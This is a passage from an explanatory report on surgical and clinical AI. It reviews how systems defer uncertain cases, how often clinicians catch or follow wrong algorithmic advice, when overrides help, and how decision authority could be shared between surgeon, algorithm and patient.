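Published tests of these methods on surgical patients are hard to find. In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to forecast instrument movements during an operation and believed they were the first to apply it to surgical guidance. *Perforator-Aware Explainable Microsurgical Intelligence for Basilar Trunk Aneurysm Reconstruction* included conformal deferral in a system for operations on rare brain aneurysms, but this was a retrospective study at one hospital.

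A more informative test concerns the critical view of safety, which surgeons try to reach before applying the first clip during gallbladder removal. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) built software that analyses the 90 seconds before the first clip and either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to check again. They had 1,000 videos from 54 institutions, with three experts rating each video, and kept 300 for a single final test.

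Xiang and colleagues first set the threshold by the standard conformal method, so that the software would wrongly confirm no more than 10% of inadequate views on average. They then looked at 39 disputed test videos, in which only one of three experts had considered the view adequate. The software wrongly confirmed eight of them, or 21%. This can happen because the limit applies only to the average, so a low error rate on clearly inadequate views can offset a high one on disputed views. A surgeon who trusted the 10% figure would underestimate the risk of error in the cases where she most needed a second opinion.

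A stricter rule, which required the 10% limit to hold separately for disputed videos, each country group and each group of equipment makers, wrongly confirmed two of the 39. But under this rule the software confirmed only 10% of adequate views in time, compared with 35% under the standard rule, so it would have prompted a surgeon with a good view to check again in nine cases out of ten.

The difference between eight errors and two is based on few videos, and a disputed view is not the same as an unfamiliar patient. Still, the same method could protect any group that a hospital can identify in its calibration data, if the group is large enough. Xiang and colleagues calculate how many calibration cases a group needs for 90% confidence that its error rate is within a given limit. A 10% limit needs 22 cases, a 5% limit needs 45, and a 1% limit needs 230, provided the software makes no errors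 on any of them. A single hospital might need decades to collect 230 cases of a rare anatomical variant.

### A patient who looks ordinary

All four methods are limited to what is in the record. If two patients have identical records, they get identical scores, so the system must answer both cases or defer both.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, 50 had an unrecorded feature that raised their true risk to 24%. If the records otherwise look alike, each method fails to find them:

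- Their distance from the training data is the same as everyone else's.
- Several models trained on these records would all estimate about 5%.
- Conformal prediction would give all 1,000 patients the set {no complication}. Set coverage would be 95% overall, above a target of 90%, but only 76% for the 50.
- A learned rule could protect the 50 only by deferring all 1,000.

A larger training population would not help, because the fact would still be missing from the record. The methods can do better if something else in the record is associated with that fact. For example, earlier radiotherapy might not have its own field, but an old cancer diagnosis or a particular scan could suggest it.

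*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this problem. A small language model read the preoperative records of 181 patients with liver cancer and diagnosed which type they had. The same model then rated whether the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis, without seeing its earlier answer. The system accepted the highest-rated half of the diagnoses and deferred the rest. Qiu and colleagues repeated this after removing information from the records.

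| Information available | Correct, all 181 patients | Correct, accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Radiologists' conclusions removed | 86.2% | 94.5% |
| All imaging removed | 79.0% | 84.6% |

Without imaging, 14 of the 91 accepted diagnoses were wrong, compared with one when the record was complete. The system had to accept half of the cases however poor the evidence was, which partly explains the increase. Running the model five times did not expose the errors, because several patients got the same wrong diagnosis repeatedly, so a doctor who trusted agreement between runs would have been falsely reassured.

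Missing imaging leaves a visible gap in the record, so a system can have a rule to defer when an expected test is absent. The rule works only if the record distinguishes "no" from "unknown", and the NSQIP calculator removes that distinction by defaulting to "No". If it kept "unknown" as a separate answer, it could withhold its estimate until someone had checked.

If the record has no field for a feature, the system cannot detect that the information is missing. The record of the man with colon cancer can be complete and no further than usual from the training data, and the system's estimate can be confident, even though his surgeon can see the radiotherapy scars on his abdomen. No deferral threshold will catch his case, so his safety depends on someone noticing that the estimate leaves out his radiotherapy.

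### The cost of deferring too often

Developers have to choose a threshold between deferring every case and deferring none. A system that deferred every case would make no errors of its own, but it would not help anyone. Because unfamiliar patients are rare, even a good detector produces many false alarms.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80% of them and 10% of the others. The system then withholds its advice for 40 unfamiliar patients and 95 familiar ones. If a surgeon spends 15 minutes on each of these cases, the reviews take about 34 hours, or roughly 50 minutes for each unfamiliar patient found. That may be a good use of time before a major planned operation, when a mistake could be irreversible. During an operation, unnecessary interruptions could be dangerous.

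Strict safety checks can make a system defer even when it performs well. Qiu and colleagues proposed that a hospital first test the system on 120 of its own patients and allow automatic acceptance only if it could be reasonably confident that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses were right. They simulated this check 200 times with different random selections of patients. When imaging or the radiologists' conclusions were missing, the check rightly made the system defer every patient in nearly every simulation. But it also did so in 72% of the simulations with complete records, where 98.9% of accepted diagnoses were correct. Only about 60 of the 120 test patients had accepted diagnoses, so one error was enough to fail the check.

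Deferral can also leave the clinician with little useful information. The set {complication, no complication} only shows a surgeon that the model could not rule out either outcome, whereas a risk estimate of 40% would at least help her compare options. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory does not settle how a decision-maker should best use such a set. A system that defers could also give its reason, for instance that only three training patients were over 90, so that the surgeon knows what to check.

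The right threshold also depends on who receives the deferred cases. In Uganda, a system that answered half of the visits would free scarce specialists for the harder half, but only if the clinic had enough specialists to review those cases promptly. Otherwise, the children with the most complicated epilepsy would wait longest. Whether deferral reduces total errors depends on how well clinicians handle the deferred cases.

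## Whether clinicians catch the algorithm's mistakes

The surgeon treating the man with colon cancer knows things that the NSQIP calculator does not take into account, such as his earlier radiotherapy and roughly how often bowel joins leak at her own hospital. Such knowledge can justify an override, which is a clinician's decision to act against a system's advice. But a surgeon can also override advice that was right, or accept advice that she had every chance to recognise as wrong.

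### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic case for overriding a formula. In his example, a formula uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion to estimate a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would still rely on the 90% estimate. The formula has no input for broken legs, and they are so rare that its developers would have had little reason to include one.

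The example is persuasive because the fact is certain, the formula ignores it, and its effect is large and obvious. Earlier radiotherapy is also certain and ignored by the formula, but its effect is harder to judge. In the invented register, nine of 30 irradiated men had a serious complication, and with so few patients the underlying rate could be from about 15% to 49%. Even the low end of that range meets the hospital's 15% threshold for an intensive-care bed, so the surgeon has a good reason to book one despite the calculator's estimate of 14%.

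The surgeon's feeling that the man "looks frail" would be a weaker reason. She could be mistaken, and the calculator already uses his ASA class and his dependence on others, so she might count the same weakness twice.

Meehl's book is better known for its evidence against expert judgement. In most of the comparisons he found, simple statistical rules predicted at least as well as clinicians. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16%.

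Those studies mostly compared a rule with a clinician working alone, so they don't show whether a clinician could improve on a rule by occasionally correcting it. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

### When overriding does more good than harm

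Let p be the share of cases in which the system's advice is wrong. Let s be the chance that the clinician overrides wrong advice and chooses correctly, and f the chance that she overrides advice that was right. B is the average harm that a correct override prevents, and H is the average harm that a mistaken override causes. Overriding then helps patients overall if:

p × s × B > (1 − p) × f × H

Suppose a system advises on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 50 of them. A surgeon corrects 60% of the errors, which helps 30 patients. She also overrides 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, which harms 95. If her mistakes and the system's are equally serious, her patients would have done better overall if she had always followed the system. Her overrides are worthwhile only if each correct one prevents more than about three times the harm that a mistaken one causes.

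The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. If the system is wrong about only ten patients, the same surgeon helps six and harms 99, so each correct override would have to prevent more than 16 times as much harm as each mistaken one causes.

She could do better by overriding only when she can name a decisive fact that the model lacks. Suppose this lowers the share of the system's errors she overrides to 40% and the share of its correct recommendations she overrides to 1%. With 50 errors among 1,000 recommendations, she would help 20 patients and harm about ten, though she would miss more errors than before.

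### Surgeons compared with risk tools

The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023) describes a study in which Marwaha and colleagues tested how much surgeons' intuition adds to a risk model at a Boston hospital. Just before an operation, they texted the surgeon to ask whether the patient's risk of complications or death was below average, average or above average, and they collected answers for 216 patients. They also built a model from the records of 9,182 patients at the same hospital, using the data that the NSQIP calculator uses.

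The surgeons' answers predicted complications with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for the model. Combining the two also gave 0.83, so on average the surgeons' intuition did not improve the model's predictions. Senior surgeons judged risk more accurately than trainees.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the surgeons, who could give only three answers. By a rough calculation from the published shares, two patients chosen at random would have received the same answer about 39% of the time. Such ties count as half in the AUROC, which tends to lower the surgeons' AUROC. The model also had the advantage of local data. In the review by Wale and colleagues, the NSQIP calculator's median AUROC for complications was 0.60. A surgeon who scores 0.70 might therefore rank patients better than the calculator does at many hospitals, although AUROCs from different groups of patients are not strictly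 comparable.

The study also provides little evidence about "broken legs", cases where the model lacks a decisive fact about the patient. If this applied to one patient in 50, the 216 patients would include about four such cases, too few to change the combined AUROC visibly. Most of the surgeons worked in trauma and emergency surgery, where they may have had little time to learn such facts.

In *Comparing clinical judgment with the MySurgeryRisk algorithm for preoperative risk assessment*, Brennan, Puri and colleagues (2019) had 20 physicians assess 150 surgical cases in a simulation, before and after seeing the algorithm's estimates. The physicians' first estimates had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69, depending on the complication, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for the algorithm. Their second estimates were significantly better for the risk of kidney injury and of a long stay in intensive care.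 But they could not examine the patients, so they had little chance of finding anything the algorithm had missed.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone was better. This suggests, indirectly, that a surgeon's corrections are most useful for the unfamiliar patients on whom a surgical model is weak, provided that she can tell which patients those are.

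### Wrong overlays on gallbladder images

The most direct surgical test is the experiment with incorrect overlays mentioned earlier. Morais and colleagues (2026, *Surgical Endoscopy*) showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. The overlays were mock-ups, so the researchers could decide which suggestions were wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

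The surgeons accepted 76.9% of the correct overlays but caught only 39.4% of the wrong ones, so they accepted correct and wrong overlays at similar rates. As a test for wrong overlays, their verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 58%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

Suppose ten in every 100 overlays are wrong and surgeons respond to them as they did in this experiment:

| | Correct overlays | Wrong overlays | Share wrong |
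|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Accepted | 69.2 | 6.1 | 8% |
| Rejected | 20.8 | 3.9 | 16% |

The surgeon's check lowers the share of wrong overlays only from 10% to 8%, and five of every six overlays the surgeon rejects are correct. By the condition above, the check still helps if preventing an error matters more than about five times as much as avoiding a mistaken rejection. This is likely when the error could lead to a cut bile duct.

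If all 71 responses were independent, the acceptance rate for wrong suggestions could be anywhere from about 49% to 72%. The real uncertainty is greater because the same 19 surgeons gave about four responses each. An acceptance rate alone also does not distinguish automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong, from ordinary misreading of the anatomy. A surgeon who accepts a wrong overlay might have chosen the same wrong place without it.

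Still images leave out much of what a surgeon uses to find her way. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes how she pulls on tissue, watches structures appear as she dissects, and compares what she sees with the scan and with the variants she knows. She might therefore catch more errors in a real operation. But she would also be tired and under time pressure, and after weeks of mostly correct overlays she might have stopped checking. The experiment used a mock system and put no patient at risk, so it cannot show which influence is stronger.

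Navigation systems are also hard to check. Cho (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, describes experiments in which users judged how well X-ray images and a three-dimensional model were aligned for spinal surgery. They could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to verify the alignment. A similar study of the pelvis had the same result. The display is probably part of the problem, since a misalignment of a few millimetres can be hard for anyone to see in a flat picture.

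### How other clinicians respond to wrong advice

Larger experiments come from outside surgery. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't include a comparison with radiologists working alone, so they don't show how much of each gap came from correct suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones hurting.

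In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to decide, with and without AI predictions, whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Ordinary predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and biased ones lowered it by 11.3 points.

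Those predictions were scores from an image model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested written advice from a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan to receive either correct ChatGPT-4o advice on six written cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians could ignore the advice and consult other sources. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group given correct advice and 73.3% in the group given some wrong advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered it by about 28 points on those cases.

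A newer preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, tested treatment decisions instead of diagnoses. Hudes reports in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the researchers gave 225 physicians written cases of critically ill patients with brain conditions, along with AI advice, some of which steered them towards a harmful choice. Only two physicians noticed that the advice had been manipulated.

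Pathologists did much better in an experiment in which they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, recorded 28 experts' estimates before and after they saw AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but it sometimes led them to replace a correct first estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

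| Experiment | Measure | With wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms rated correctly, by experience | 20 to 46% | 80 to 82% with correct advice |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Accuracy of diagnosis | 61.7% | 73.0% without advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | Accuracy over six cases | 73.3%, three of six wrong | 84.9%, all advice correct |
| Preprint described by Hudes | Harmful decisions | 49.4% | 2.0% with sound advice |
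| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct first estimates overturned | 7% | None without advice, by definition |

The rows measure different things, so the table can't show which specialty is most easily misled. All five experiments used cases on a screen, and in some experiments researchers planted many more errors than a usable product would make. If a real system is wrong once in 100 cases, a clinician has less reason to check each answer and may catch a smaller share of the errors than these participants did.

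The evidence on whether surgeons catch errors in language models' answers is more specific to surgery but less direct. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases, then could revise their ratings after seeing expert reference answers. They withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and granted it in only 2.59%, which Leon and colleagues interpret as a tendency to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning. Another explanation is that the surgeons deferred to the experts just as they had deferred to the models. The study also measured how surgeons rated the answers, not whether they would act on them in surgery.

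Wrong advice from software should also be compared with the errors surgeons make without it. *Surgeon biases and mental shortcuts risk patient safety* (OR Manager, 2025) summarises a review of 21 studies of surgeons that found 38 cognitive biases and mental shortcuts. Overconfidence was among those linked to errors and patient harm. A tool that occasionally misleads a surgeon could still prevent more errors than it causes, as the pathology advice did.

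### Explanations, training and judging first

Developers often propose explanations as the remedy, because a clinician who can see why a model reached its answer might notice a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing some clinicians a heat map of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model. With the biased models, the maps often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The biased predictions still lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points among clinicians who saw the maps, compared with 11.3 among those who saw only the predictions. The difference of about two points was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of nearly three points to a gain of seven. The maps may have helped modestly, but they clearly did not restore the clinicians' accuracy.

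Clinicians may also like an explanation they have misunderstood. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* asked surgeons how satisfied they were with different ways of explaining an overlay, and acknowledges that some may have only partly understood an explanation that satisfied them. A better measure would be how many wrong overlays the surgeons rejected with each kind of explanation.

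A system could display its confidence so that clinicians would know which answers to check, but this works only if that confidence indicates how likely an answer is to be right. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, summarise studies of general medical models and conclude that the models' reported confidence carries little information about whether their answers are right. Their own system, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options, did better on this measure for most tasks, but they did not test whether clinicians made better decisions with it.

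There is little evidence on whether training helps. All the physicians in the Qazi trial had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, and the erroneous advice still misled them. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it could not test whether they would have done worse. Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

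Another proposal is to have clinicians record their own judgement before the system shows its advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This raises both s and f in the notation above, so the net effect depends on how often the system errs and how serious each kind of mistake is. The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

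In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues (2025) compared having a language model give its opinion before the clinician with having the clinician go first. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with ordinary reference sources. The difference between the two orders was not significant. But the AI scored 90% on its own, so the trial mainly tested how well clinicians used good advice. It provides little evidence on whether having clinicians judge first protects patients when the advice is bad.

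If clinicians record their judgement before seeing the algorithm's advice, a hospital can later count how often the advice changed a decision and in which direction. A surgeon planning a colon operation has time for this. During an operation, a pause before every overlay would be hard to tolerate, although the software could wait for the surgeon to point out the cystic duct before labelling it.

### When no alert comes

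The errors discussed so far involve following wrong advice, which researchers call errors of commission. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes these from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt her. An anaesthetist who relies on the Hypotension Prediction Index might watch the pressure trace less closely and notice a fall later than she would have without the alarm. Advice to "check what the AI says" does not help here, because there is no wrong recommendation to check.

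In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured how often people miss errors that software fails to flag and how often they follow false alerts. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs for invented patients, with and without alert software. In simple cases, correct alerts reduced the share of students who missed a prescribing error by 38 percentage points compared with having no software. When the software failed to raise a needed alert, the share was 33 points higher than with no software. When it raised a false alert, 66% of the students followed it.

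Students have less experience than surgeons, so the size of the effect may differ for surgeons, but its direction still matters for deferral, where a system withholds some of its predictions. Jabbour and colleagues studied deferral in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), with 259 clinicians who diagnosed and treated patients in written cases. The clinicians' accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% with inaccurate predictions, and 64% when the system withheld those predictions and told them so.

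Deferral prevented most of the damage, but clinicians who knew that the system had abstained still missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians who had no AI. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was clearly wrong. If surgeons respond in the same way, a deferred patient could be less likely to get extra monitoring than in a hospital without the system. A message such as "too few similar patients to estimate this risk" might then be safer than a blank field.

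Prompts can also prevent omissions. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* (2026) randomised surgeons to watch videos of real injuries during bowel operations with or without overlays from EUREKA, software that highlights anatomy. In one video, recognition of the injury was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay. The 95% confidence interval ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or a small harm.

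The less qualified surgeons seemed to benefit, but those with a Japanese certificate of skill in keyhole surgery recognised the injury less often with the overlay (70.4%) than without it (84.6%). That difference was not significant either, and the researchers regard the idea that overlays distract experienced surgeons as speculation. Surgeons did not report more nonexistent injuries with the overlay, which is reassuring, although in a real operation a false suspicion followed by a second look would do little harm.

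### Overrides in practice

Experiments with planted errors cannot show how often clinicians catch mistakes at work, where they know the patient and can order another test. The best field data concern an old technology, the computer reading that electrocardiographs print above the heart trace. *Black Box Warning*, a 2026 article on language models, cites a study by Bogun and colleagues (2004) of 382 patients whose traces a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors failed to correct the reading for 92 of them, about a quarter, and 39 received unnecessary treatment, such as drugs that prevent clotting and can cause bleeding.

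The doctors caught about three quarters of the errors, a better rate than in most of the experiments, but they had the trace in front of them and were trained to read it. A surgeon looking at a predicted risk of 14% can check the inputs and ask what the calculator leaves out, but she can't see that the number is wrong, because risk isn't visible in the patient's body or on a scan.

In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Adrian Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 drug alerts that clinicians had overridden and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of the appropriate ones.

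On these figures, clinicians' overrides were right more than four times as often as they were wrong. Drug alerts are very different from the formulas to which clinicians were found to see too many exceptions, so the two findings may not conflict. The alerts follow simple rules and are often irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them is usually correct. The same habit would be dangerous with a system that was nearly always right. The study also started from overridden alerts, so it did not count the wrong alerts that clinicians obeyed.

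Comparable data for surgical AI are hard to find. The review of gallbladder software found that researchers inconsistently report surgeons' overrides and what happened when the software failed. There may be little to report yet. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, a survey about robotic surgery, 79.2% of respondents had never used AI during an operation, yet 75.5% were confident about relying on clinically validated tools.

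To estimate s and f, a hospital would need to record every recommendation, not just the ones surgeons overrode, along with what the surgeon would otherwise have done and how the patient fared. Because one patient's outcome seldom shows which choice was right, the hospital would have to compare many similar patients, but the patients for whom surgeons most need to override the algorithm are the ones the hospital sees least often.

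### Loss of skill

A clinician can catch an error only if she could have done the task herself. Many reviews warn that people who rely on AI will lose this ability, but few studies have measured this loss. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for growths that could become cancer. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports on a study of how doctors' unaided performance changed after their clinics introduced AI.

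The study, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), covered four centres in Poland. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the software and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

A fall of that size would matter to patients, since a missed growth can turn into cancer. But the researchers compared two periods without randomising anyone. The patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been busier or may have chosen to use AI for patients they expected to have growths. The study also covered only a few months, so it can't show whether the doctors' performance would have recovered after a period without the software.

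*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* argues that the real test for trainees is whether they still perform well without the guidance. The gallbladder navigation study mentioned earlier did not follow its trainees to see what they had learned. Researchers could randomise trainees to several months of operating with or without the overlay, then have both groups identify the safe area for dissection in new cases with the software switched off.

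## Who should have the final decision

Clinicians miss many of an algorithm's mistakes and also reject correct advice, so keeping a human in charge does not guarantee the better decision. Someone still needs final authority to decide what happens when the clinician's judgment, the algorithm's advice and the patient's wishes differ.

For the man with colon cancer, the surgeon's and the algorithm's estimates of the risk of a serious complication may differ, with one at 14% and the other at 30%. More evidence could show which estimate is better, but whether the risk is worth taking for the chance of a cure depends on what he values. A hospital can divide the work of estimating risk between the surgeon and the algorithm in several ways, but the patient should decide whether to accept that risk.

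### The clinician always decides

In most hospitals, the surgeon already has the final decision. According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), the surgeon, or in some situations the anaesthetist, is still ultimately responsible for the patient's safety. This arrangement has several advantages. A surgeon can examine a patient, notice radiotherapy scars and ask how the patient lives. The patient also has a named person to question if something goes wrong.

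A surgeon who has the final decision may be less accurate than the algorithm for most of her patients. Suppose that, of 1,000 hypothetical patients, 950 resemble those used to develop the algorithm and 50 do not. The algorithm chooses the worse option for 4% of the similar patients and 40% of the others. The surgeon chooses it for 8% of the similar patients and 15% of the others. The algorithm alone would make 58 errors (5.8%), while the surgeon alone would average 83.5 (8.35%).

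Showing her the algorithm's advice could lead to better or worse decisions. Suppose she corrects 60% of its errors but also overturns 10% of its right recommendations, as in the earlier example of free overriding. About 117 patients would then get the worse option, more than if she had never seen the advice.

A surgeon with final authority should still listen to her colleagues. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that surgeons who think of themselves as the sole decision-maker may dismiss a team member's concern, sometimes with catastrophic results. Software that shows its warnings to the whole team could help a nurse speak up, but it could also leave people unsure who is in charge.

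### Advice as the default

A hospital could instead make the system's recommendation the default and require the surgeon to record a reason for overriding it. If she then corrected 40% of the system's errors and overrode only 1% of its correct recommendations, about 44 patients in 1,000 would get the worse option. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the rule is attractive when a system is usually right.

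A surgeon may be unable to challenge an algorithm's recommendation. In *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) argue that machine learning may make decisions more accurate but also more opaque. A clinician who cannot see the grounds for a recommendation has trouble judging how reliable it is, and they think this can undermine her authority as an expert. For example, a surgeon might be able to explain why she favours a smaller operation but not why the algorithm favours a larger one.

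The rule also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, because accepting takes one click while overriding takes a written explanation that a lawyer might later read. A hospital could correct this by asking for a short reason either way before an irreversible operation. For the man with colon cancer, "earlier abdominal radiotherapy, not included in estimate" would be enough.

### A second clinician when surgeon and system disagree

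In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a way to resolve disagreements with the system without treating it as a colleague. They write about diagnosis, but their argument also applies to surgical decisions.

When a physician disagrees with a colleague's second opinion, the two can exchange reasons, and the one in charge has to justify rejecting the other's view. An AI system cannot take part in that exchange. Techniques for explaining its output show which inputs mattered, but the physician has to interpret them, and the system does not respond to her objections. She therefore has a burden of proof that is hard to meet, because she should not dismiss an accurate system without justification and cannot resolve the disagreement by discussing it with the system.

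Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement" sends a case to another physician when the system disagrees with the first. If the two agree, nobody needs to do anything more. Kempt and Nagel compare the system to a trusted colleague who gives a dissenting opinion and dies before anyone can discuss it. They would not let the physician simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

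The error rate can look very low if a second surgeon decides the cases in which the first surgeon and the algorithm disagree. Suppose that each decision in the invented comparison has two options, and that the first surgeon's errors are independent of the algorithm's within each group of patients. The two would then disagree on 129 of every 1,000 patients. If the second surgeon were as accurate on those patients as surgeons are in general, the final error rate would be 1.8%.

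That is optimistic, because disputed cases are probably harder than average. If the second surgeon were right in only half of these cases, the error rate would be 7.1%, higher than the algorithm's alone. She would have to be right in about 60% of them to match the algorithm. At 15 minutes each, the 129 reviews would take about 32 hours.

The rule does not protect patients when the surgeon and the system make the same mistake. Jongsma and Sand reply in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof is symmetrical, so a physician must also justify agreeing with the system. In the invented comparison, the surgeon and the algorithm agree on the worse option for about six patients, and that number would be higher if both relied on the same incomplete record.

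A surgeon's agreement with the algorithm is also weak evidence if she saw its advice first. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge that physicians might work backwards from the machine's diagnosis to their own. They suggest either having the system respond only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis, or appealing to professional ethics. The experiments on wrong advice give little reason to rely on ethics alone, since many of the clinicians in them were presumably trying to get the answer right.

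For risk estimates, the hospital also has to define disagreement. A sensible rule would count only differences that would change the patient's care.

### Authority that depends on the patient

In the invented comparison, the algorithm is better for familiar patients and the surgeon is better for unfamiliar ones. The obvious arrangement is to let each decide for the group they handle better. This requires a system that can identify unfamiliar patients and refer them to the surgeon.

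| Arrangement | Errors, 950 familiar | Errors, 50 unfamiliar | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 38 | 20 | 5.8% |
| Surgeon alone | 76 | 7.5 | 8.35% |
| Perfect handover | 38 | 7.5 | 4.55% |
| Imperfect handover | 41.8 | 13.75 | About 5.6% |

With imperfect handover, the system refers half of the unfamiliar patients and 10% of the familiar ones to the surgeon, at random within each group. The surgeon therefore decides for 25 unfamiliar patients, with a 15% error rate, and the algorithm decides for the other 25, with a 40% error rate. She also decides for 95 familiar patients, for whom the algorithm would have made fewer errors.

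Perfect handover prevents 12.5 of the algorithm's 58 errors, but imperfect handover prevents only about 2.5 and requires 120 surgical reviews. On average, handing over an unfamiliar patient prevents 0.25 errors, while handing over a familiar one adds 0.04. Handover therefore reduces total errors as long as the system hands over fewer than about six familiar patients for every unfamiliar one.

Assuming random selection could lead to errors in either direction. A good detector might pick out the familiar patients whose cases are difficult for the algorithm, and handing them over would then be useful. But it might also miss the unfamiliar patients whose records look most ordinary, and the algorithm's errors may be worst for those patients.

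The sums count every error as equally harmful. If errors in unfamiliar patients did more than about three times as much harm as errors in familiar ones, the surgeon alone would cause less total harm than the algorithm alone, despite making more errors. This could happen if errors in familiar patients mostly led to an unnecessary night in intensive care, while errors in unfamiliar patients led to the wrong operation.

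These figures also assume that the algorithm does not influence the surgeon. If she still sees its advice when it hands over an unfamiliar patient, her error rate on such patients might rise from 15% to, say, 30%. The total error rate with perfect handover would then be 5.3% instead of 4.55%. If her error rate rose to 40%, handing over would not reduce errors at all. Withholding the doubtful advice avoids this problem, although clinicians may take the absence of advice as reassurance.

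A surgeon's accuracy might also change over several years if she makes only 120 of every 1,000 decisions, because she gets less practice and many of the cases she does see are unusual. A hospital could have her decide a sample of ordinary cases as well, which would maintain her skills and show whether the algorithm still outperforms her.

### Systems that act alone

Letting a system act without human approval makes the most sense for a narrow task with a measurable goal, where asking a person first would cause delay and errors are easy to reverse. A plausible example is an infusion pump that makes small changes to a drug dose within limits set by the anaesthetist. It can respond every few seconds, and its performance doesn't decline through fatigue.

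An algorithm can perform a narrow task correctly and still fail an unusual patient. A pump could hold mean arterial pressure at exactly 70 mmHg in a man who needs it higher, so the anaesthetist has to set a target for each patient and be able to take over.

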